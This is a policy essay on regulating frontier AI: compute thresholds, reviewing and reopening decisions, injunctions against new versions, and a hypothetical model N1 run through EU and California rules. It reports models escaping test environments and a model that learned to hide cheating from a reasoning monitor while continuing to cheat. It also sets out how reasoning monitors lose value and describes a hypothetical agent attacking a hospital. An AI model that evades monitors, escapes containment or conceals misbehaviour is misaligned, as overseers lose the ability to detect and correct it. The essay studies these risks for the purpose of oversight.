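*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the price of running a finished model, and it has fallen because of cheaper chips, competition between sellers and better methods. After adjusting for the first two, the paper estimates that efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 each year. Cheaper chips do not change the number of operations in a training run, so falling prices are not evidence that a compute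 threshold is out of date.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Better training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because a dangerous model may now fall below it. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes this argument and adds that lowering the threshold will eventually stop working. If one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody could enforce a limit on compute.

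Training runs have grown, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, and Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ two years later, about 22 times as much. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models now covers dozens, including some that no longer lead in any area. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

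Both arguments are sound, but they concern different dangers. A threshold meant to catch a fixed ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, should fall as models need less compute to reach it, while one meant to catch the most advanced models should rise with them. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says in its guidelines that it does not take this to mean a fixed level. The text of the Act therefore supports raising the threshold. But a model as capable as the most worrying one of 2023 could then leave the tier merely because better models exist, even though it would be no safer.

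### Changing the number in the rule

The Commission can change the threshold by *delegated act*, a measure that amends parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. In its guidelines, the Commission describes itself as "empowered" to do this, which sounds more optional than the article does, though "when necessary" already leaves it a lot of room to wait.

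The Commission has used that leeway. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that it would brief the member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported on 9 April that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

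The disagreement over direction probably explains part of the delay, and the timing may explain more. Providers had spent a year preparing for duties tied to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new threshold just before August 2026 would have disrupted that work. That was a fair reason to wait until enforcement began, but it gets weaker every month.

Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have removed nearly all of them from the tier in mid-2025. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, the tier would be as crowded as before within about a year and a half of a tenfold increase.

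How often the number needs review depends on how far it can drift before it causes trouble. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of *f* each year and a drift by a factor of *k* is tolerable, the review should come every

*t* = ln *k* / ln *f* years

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has historically grown by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, a threshold allowed to drift tenfold relative to the largest runs needs review every 18 months, or about every nine months if it is allowed to drift only threefold. The EU's threshold was already 32 months old when enforcement began.

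Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews and a framework for adjusting thresholds, with assessments by regulators and expert groups. The Commission's research centre published the study, but it does not represent the Commission's position. One version would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In Epoch's middle projection, about 11 notable models will reach that threshold in 2030, which is a manageable number for a regulator. The weakness is that a developer cannot know how much compute a rival has used. The AI Office could solve this by publishing a figure every January, because providers above the threshold must already report their compute totals to it.

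California's law guarantees a regular review of its threshold, which the EU's law does not, but the reviewing agency has less power to make changes. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are to use, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. These criteria are sensible, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass an amendment to make them.

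### Naming the version and the date

The easiest remedy is for the decision-maker to write down exactly what the finding covers. A product name is not enough. For example, OpenAI offered developers at least three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and a finding about one is only indirect evidence about the others.

An examiner with access to the weights can identify the exact version by computing a *hash*, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. The finding can state the hash, the date, the filters and settings in use, and whether the system could search the web.

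A customer of a hosted service cannot compute a hash of the model file, because the file stays with the company. The next best method is to rerun a fixed set of prompts from the original test every month. Large changes in the answers show that something has changed, but not whether it was the model, a filter or the company's standing instructions. Similar answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update may affect only subjects the prompts do not cover.

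A finding that names one version of a model can be too narrow to be useful. A company that loses a case about version 4 can release version 5 and say that the ruling does not apply. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because the European Commission treats every version that a provider makes from one main training run as the same model. The provider must therefore keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date across every fine-tuned version, and cannot escape a designation by renaming one.

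That definition works for duties that continue over time, but using it for copyright or data protection would be a mistake. Two versions from one training run may be the same model under the AI Act even though fine-tuning has made one far less likely to reproduce a song. Whether a version still contains the song depends on its current weights, so the claimant needs a test of that version.

### Reassessing and reopening EU decisions

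If the Commission designates a model as a systemic-risk model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

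Suppose the Commission designated a model in January because it matched the best available at operating a computer. By July, three rivals are far ahead and most of the model's business customers have left. The provider can cite both changes as new reasons to reconsider the designation, but not a complaint that the January benchmarks were badly chosen. It could have raised that complaint at the time, and the place for it is a court challenge to the original decision.

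Six months is a reasonable wait for officials with a small staff, but long compared with the life of a model. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra as the top model on its capabilities index. In November, OpenAI published the system card for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. By the time a provider is allowed to ask for reassessment, it may care more about its next model than the one the decision covers.

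The larger gap is that this route is open only to providers of models that the Commission has designated under the criteria in Annex XIII. If a model entered the tier by crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, which is when the model is likely to be closest to the frontier. The model may have fallen far behind two years later, but Article 52 gives the provider no fixed occasion to say so. The Commission could address this in its guidelines by accepting the same kind of request from these providers.

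If the facts change substantially, the Commission can also reverse its decision that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. It can also reopen a case it has closed. Under Article 6(2) of its implementing regulation, the grounds include remedies that did not work, broken commitments and "a significant change to the systemic risks" that the model poses in the EU.

That last ground is useful because it does not require wrongdoing. If researchers discovered that a simple add-on let an old model run cyberattacks unaided, the Commission could reopen the case even though the weights were the same. But the regulation does not specify how large a change has to be, and the ground covers only "the model concerned". Under the Commission's broad definition, that includes later versions from the same training run, but the Commission needs a new case if the provider trains a new model from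 scratch.

### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law instead allows some updates to be approved before they exist. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It still needs one for a significant change that the plan does not cover.

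The plan for a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs might let the manufacturer retrain it for new cameras, on condition that it still detects at least 88% of the cancers in a fixed test set. The size of the test set matters because a worse version can pass by luck. With 500 cancers, a version whose true detection rate had slipped to 86% would still pass about one time in ten. A manufacturer that retrained the program repeatedly and kept whichever version passed would succeed much more often. A good protocol therefore limits how many times the manufacturer can use the same test set, or requires fresh cases for each update.

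This is the best remedy for a narrow product, because the regulator's decision covers the next version and the company knows the conditions beforehand. It fails when nobody can list the changes in advance. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what abilities the next training run will produce, so it cannot write a test for each of them. The remedy could still work for single, well-defined facts about such a model. For instance, a court or the parties to a settlement could specify a set of prompts for nine song lyrics, and the developer could run them on every new version before release.

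The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has a looser version of the same idea. A provider that has signed the code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must generally have passed the code's full risk assessment. For each risk, the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to arise and know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could make it worse. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require.

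The rule saves a lot of duplicated work, because a company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model should not have to pay for a complete new evaluation. The rule's weak point is the benchmarks. If the tasks are too easy, as METR's were for Mythos 5, equal scores show very little. A model that is better at recognising tests may also score lower on dangerous abilities without being less capable.

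Small differences can also add up. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the one before, the last would score nine points above the first, although no single step looked important. A provider can catch this by always comparing new models with the original reference model, and the AI Office should ask which model the provider used for comparison.

### Injunctions that reach the next version

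German courts have a long-established rule for defendants who slightly change a prohibited act and carry on. Under the *Kerntheorie*, or core theory, an injunction covers the act the court prohibited and any other act that is the same in its essential features. If the defendant commits either, the claimant can seek enforcement without a new lawsuit, and the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

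The injunction against Suno will probably test how this applies to AI models. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4, and Conventus Law notes that the judgment leaves open until the enforcement stage whether the injunction covers later versions. The answer may depend on which prohibited act is at issue.

The prohibition on output is the easiest to extend to a new model. If version 5 sets the lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" to the original melody, a listener will hear the same infringement, so it should not matter which weights produced it. GEMA could rerun its old prompts and compare the results.

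The prohibition on holding the songs in the model is harder to apply to version 5, which has different weights that the Munich judges never examined. GEMA can argue that storing the same six songs in another model is essentially the same act, which seems right if it can prove the storage. But it needs new evidence to do so, and Suno may have changed its training data or method. A filter on the output would not be a complete defence, because the songs could still be in the weights.

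The core theory extends an injunction to similar acts, but normally not to another song that the court never considered. A fine requires fault, and a company that removed the songs, tested the new model thoroughly and found nothing would have a good argument that it was not at fault. This gives developers a strong reason to keep records of such tests.

### Adaptability and legal certainty

Frequent revision makes it harder for developers to plan. A developer may spend a year and hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and it needs to know at the start which duties will follow. If regulators lowered the threshold halfway through, the developer could acquire duties it had no chance to prepare for. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, by contrast, objects to fixed compute thresholds. It sees the AI Act's use of them as a significant shift away from technology-neutral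 law, and wants the Act to deal with the complexity of AI supply chains in a neutral way.

A neutral test goes out of date more slowly, but it leaves the technical question open for each new model. That is too uncertain for a rule that dozens of companies have to apply before they start training.

Much of the conflict disappears if the revisions follow a timetable. Companies can plan much more easily for a threshold that changes every January than for one that might change at any time. A lower threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least six months after publication, so that nobody's duties change mid-run. A higher threshold could take effect at once, because it only relieves providers of duties, but the Commission should first check whether any model leaving the tier still needs designation.

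Findings about individual models need expiry dates too, and these should depend on who benefits from the finding. A company with a ruling against it has a strong incentive to request a review when the facts change, so an adverse finding can safely stand until the company asks. Nobody has the same incentive to reopen a finding that a model is anonymous, contains no copyrighted songs or poses no systemic risk. A favourable finding should therefore lapse when the company releases a new version or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, unless the company repeats the tests that supported it.

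## Applying such determinations to frontier models

A company that releases a frontier model may face several determinations within a year, from authorities that ask different questions about the same facts. For example, Northlake, an invented Californian company with $4 billion in annual revenue, plans a model called N1 with one trillion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Northlake has signed the EU's code of practice, and the example assumes that the rules of December 2026 still apply.

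| Date | Event | Due in the EU | Due in California | Who holds the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Northlake settles the training plan | Notice to the Commission by 15 March that N1 will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing specific to N1 | Northlake |
| 1 July 2027 | Staff start using N1 for coding and research | Continuing risk assessment, though Northlake could dispute this | A summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Northlake |
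| 1 October 2027 | Release | A full risk report to the AI Office by release | A public transparency report by release | Northlake and any outside evaluators |
| 1 January 2028 | An update makes N1 more capable | An updated risk report before the update goes out | A new transparency report if this is a "substantially modified" version | Northlake, and customers who add their own tools |
| 10 February 2028 | An agent built on N1 breaks into a hospital's network and disables its booking system for two days | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | A report within 15 days, if the event qualifies | Northlake, the customer and the hospital |

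All these deadlines bind Northlake. Neither the AI Office nor California approves models in advance, so no authority has to reach a view on N1 by a set date. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but it has much less time to act usefully, because each stage changes the facts. Officials have about six and a half months between the notice and the release, three months between the release and the update, and 40 days between the update and the incident.

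### Internal use before release

N1 is hardest to oversee between July and October. During those months, Northlake's engineers give it access to the company's code and computing clusters, the safeguards meant for customers are unfinished, and outsiders have no interface for testing it. N1 may also be helping to build its successor.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. One Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

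The EU's classification of N1 is settled by July, but the obligations that follow from it are still open to dispute. The Commission expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess risks throughout the model's life, starting with the main training run. Northlake could reply that the AI Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. If Northlake sent its last summary on 30 June, the next is due on 30 September, the day before N1's release. The office does not receive the test results and cannot delay the release.

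An employee could alert the state earlier. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 lists whistleblower protections that cover violations of the law and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. When only employees can use a model, their reports may be a regulator's best source of evidence.

### An update that may leave the weights alone

On release day, the AI Office has Northlake's risk report and the public has a shorter document. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if Northlake publishes nothing, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. Neither the documents nor the penalties require an official to decide whether N1 is safe enough to sell.

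Federal testers may have examined N1 by agreement, but outsiders will struggle to interpret a favourable result. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration reviewed its evaluation framework with the leading companies but kept the text private.

The January update causes more trouble than the release. Suppose that N1 breaks into a certain kind of network in 2% of attempts, that attempts are independent, and that software can recognise success. The October product makes up to 10 attempts per request and succeeds on 18% of requests. The January product has the same weights but makes up to 200 attempts per request, which raises its success rate to 98%.

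The extra attempts, like other computation at answer time, do not count towards the training total. At 100,000 tokens each, 200 attempts use about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what N1's training took. A hash of the weights would not reveal the change. A finding about what N1 can do therefore has to include how many attempts, how many tokens and which tools the tester allowed. Customers can add tools that Northlake never tested, so even the company may not know what N1 can do with them.

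Under the EU's code, Northlake must update its risk report before it releases a more capable version, and the higher scores rule out the shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer". In California, the duty depends on whether the new version is "substantially modified", a term SB 53 does not define. If only the number of attempts has changed, Northlake can argue that it has not modified the model at all. That argument fits the law's wording better than its purpose. The state's annual review of the definitions would be a good time to fix this.

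### One incident, two answers

Northlake would probably have to report the hospital incident to the EU but not to California. The EU's code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A two-day outage is arguably reversible, but a break-in at a hospital is a serious breach, so Northlake has five days from when it learns that its model was involved.

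California requires a report only if the event is a "critical safety incident". This includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If nobody is hurt, neither applies. If a patient is injured because of a missed appointment, the answer may depend on whether the customer told the agent to attack the hospital or the agent did so on its own, which only the logs can show. If the incident qualifies, Northlake must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

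The federal government has no comparable deadline, although it has asked for reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a task force whose leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for early warnings of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

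The investigation would then have to keep up with Northlake's releases. If it moved at the pace of the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, Northlake could release another update before officials finished reading its replies about the January version. Officials should immediately ask Northlake to preserve the logs and exact tool settings as well as the weights.

### Rules that depend on readable reasoning

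The most useful logs would contain the reasoning N1 wrote before acting. A law could require developers to monitor such text, or a company could cite its monitoring as evidence that a model is safe. Either way, the value of the monitoring depends on how the company built and trained the model.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can do before producing the next token. For a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so written reasoning on a hard problem often reveals part of the actual calculation. Models need to write down less as they learn to do more within one pass, as Anthropic has observed with Mythos 5.2.

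A developer could remove a model's need to write out its reasoning by letting it feed its internal numbers directly into its next step. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 8,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits. A company might well choose this design because it makes the model more capable, and an inspector would then have no written reasoning to read.

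Rewarding a model only for correct final answers during training does not directly push it to disguise its reasoning. If the developer also penalises suspicious reasoning, the suspicious words may disappear while the behaviour continues. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised this way learned to stop mentioning that it was cheating on coding tasks but kept cheating.

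A regulator can measure how much the reasoning text helps a monitor by planting known cases of misbehaviour. Suppose Northlake plants 200 cases of sabotage in N1's transcripts. In October, its monitor catches 180 of them when it can read the reasoning and 120 when it sees only the actions. After the January update, it catches 126 with the reasoning and 120 without. Northlake still complies with a rule that requires it to monitor the reasoning, but doing so now catches only six more cases than monitoring the actions alone.

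If a model's reasoning becomes less legible, a claim that depends on monitoring it should carry proportionately less weight. The company would have to rely more on the model's limited capabilities, on restrictions that work whatever the model intends, or on tools that read its internal activity, which are still unreliable. If a model attacked a hospital, it would also be harder to tell why.

A rule should require a result, such as catching 90% of planted sabotage, and let the developer choose the method. There is also a case for regulating the method, because a developer chooses the architecture before training and cannot easily reverse the choice afterwards. The Commission could ask about the architecture when a company gives notice of a training run. It should also ask whether anyone scored the model's reasoning text during training, because an examiner cannot tell this from the text.

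### Classifying each model

The EU's approach, one of four broad competing designs for dealing with these difficulties, is built around classifying models. N1 was correctly placed in the stricter tier more than six months before release, based on its training compute alone. Training compute is easy to calculate early, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes two other advantages. It correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and small developers are automatically exempt because large training runs are expensive. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict what a training run will produce.

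Caputo argues more broadly that these advantages depend on developers continuing to improve models mainly through bigger initial training runs, and that evidence is growing that this period is ending. Such rules miss improvements like N1's January update. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop and update a definition based on relevant capabilities. That definition would track the danger better, but nobody could apply it to N1 in March, before the model exists, so compute would still have to trigger the first notice.

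Classification also determines only which duties apply, so an official who correctly places N1 in the top tier still does not know whether Northlake should release it.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Under an entity-based law, Northlake would have the same core duties from the training plan to the hospital incident. Nobody would need to argue about whether internal use counts or whether the January update created a new model. Officials could use the company's accounts, which auditors already check, to decide whether the law applied.

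Anthropic (2026) has proposed combining the two approaches. Its June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may need less computation to train.

The main weakness of regulating only large companies is that a smaller developer could later match their models. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, another developer could match N1 two years later with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the original computation. That developer might be far too small for the law to cover. An entity-based law would deal well with new dangers, which tend to appear first at the largest companies, but it would need a way to reach smaller companies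 once those dangers had spread.

The design also does not remove the need for technical findings. If the law required Northlake to take reasonable care, someone would still have to establish what N1 could do in January and what the company knew about it. But that inquiry would follow a specific complaint, with evidence to examine, and the law would apply without it. This is a real improvement for a regulator with few staff.

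Lawfare describes a variant that the US executive branch is considering, in which a self-regulatory organisation would write rules for all frontier developers. The rules would have the force of law, and a member could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could probably hire engineers more easily than a ministry. The danger is that the industry would control it, so Lawfare recommends carefully designing its governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. That would be difficult with only a handful of frontier developers, each important to the body's budget.

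### Risk reports and outside auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes a lighter approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino summarises it, each company should have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

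The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies have since accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first compliance meeting of the board committee.

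The auditor has no deadlines, and the commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

The best argument for audits is that an auditor already inside the company can keep up with changes to a model that would outpace an official inquiry. If Northlake had signed the accord, its auditor could have examined N1 in July, when outsiders had no access. The accord also takes effect without action by Congress. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outsider with good access can find serious faults in a company's reasoning and publish them.

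METR's independence does not guarantee that other auditors will be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions, so a firm that helped Northlake design its controls could later certify them.

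ARI, an advocacy group, raises the more basic objection that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. An auditor could truthfully report that all of Northlake's controls worked as designed, even if the design ignored attacks on hospitals. Such reports help a regulator only if someone other than the company decides what the controls must achieve.

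Audits also go out of date. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting, about as often as N1 changes. Requiring a new audit whenever a company makes its system more capable, including by adding tools or allowing more attempts, would be better still. Otherwise, a report completed in October would not cover the product that attacked the hospital.

### Banning or blocking a model

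The strictest design would prevent some models from being built or released to the public. Two American texts take this approach with very different tests. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

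The ban also covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of them, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

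To prove that N1 accelerates research, the government could run a trial in which Northlake's researchers do similar tasks with and without it. Suppose they code five times as fast with N1 and coding takes up 40% of their time. Work that used to take 100 hours would then take 68, so research as a whole would be about 1.5 times as fast. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly", unless the government could show that N1 can "automate" research. A demonstration that N1 can run experiments unattended would probably be enough to show that.

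The hacking trait would be even easier to prove. One well-documented break-in during a test could be enough, and N1's attack on the hospital certainly would be. The definition of superintelligence itself is broader. According to the summary Sanders and Casar published, it includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so an examiner would have to test versions of N1 that nobody had built.

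Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use, and quotes the sponsors as saying that today's models can hack computers and automate research. This objection has little force for someone who thinks those models are already too dangerous, since they would want the bill to cover them. The better criticism is that the traits have no measurable threshold, even though the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. People facing prison should be able to tell beforehand whether the bill covers their model.

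The bill had little chance of passing in the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse in January if it doesn't pass. For the next Congress, Casar has already proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The new bill's drafters could avoid much of the difficulty by specifying the trial, the tasks and the speed-up that would trigger the ban.

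Anthropic's draft bill, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October 2026, has nearly the opposite fault. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Still, the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models worldwide, and a company should be able to make officials justify an order like that in court with evidence.

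But proving imminent catastrophic risk for N1 would be extremely hard. The government would need to show that the model could cause a catastrophe, that a person or the model itself was likely to cause one, and that it would happen soon. In July, all the relevant evidence is inside Northlake. By February, the government can prove that N1 attacked a hospital, but a two-day outage is far from a catastrophe, and Northlake would say it had fixed the fault.

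The outcome would depend largely on what the judge had to find probable. Suppose experts convince the court that N1 has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The government would lose if it had to show that the catastrophe itself was more likely than not, but it could win if it only had to show that a serious risk existed, since few people would accept a 2% chance of mass death from any other product. The word "imminent" makes the first reading more natural, so a drafter who intends the second should specify a probability and a time period in the text.

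The government would also stop many harmless models under the bill with a trait test, while the bill with a test of imminent danger would let it hold back almost none, including some that should have waited. A temporary order would reduce the harm from either mistake. For example, the government could hold a model back for 60 days because of a measured trait, and the company would have to give examiners full access during that time. To extend the order, the government would then have to persuade a judge, with the test results in evidence.
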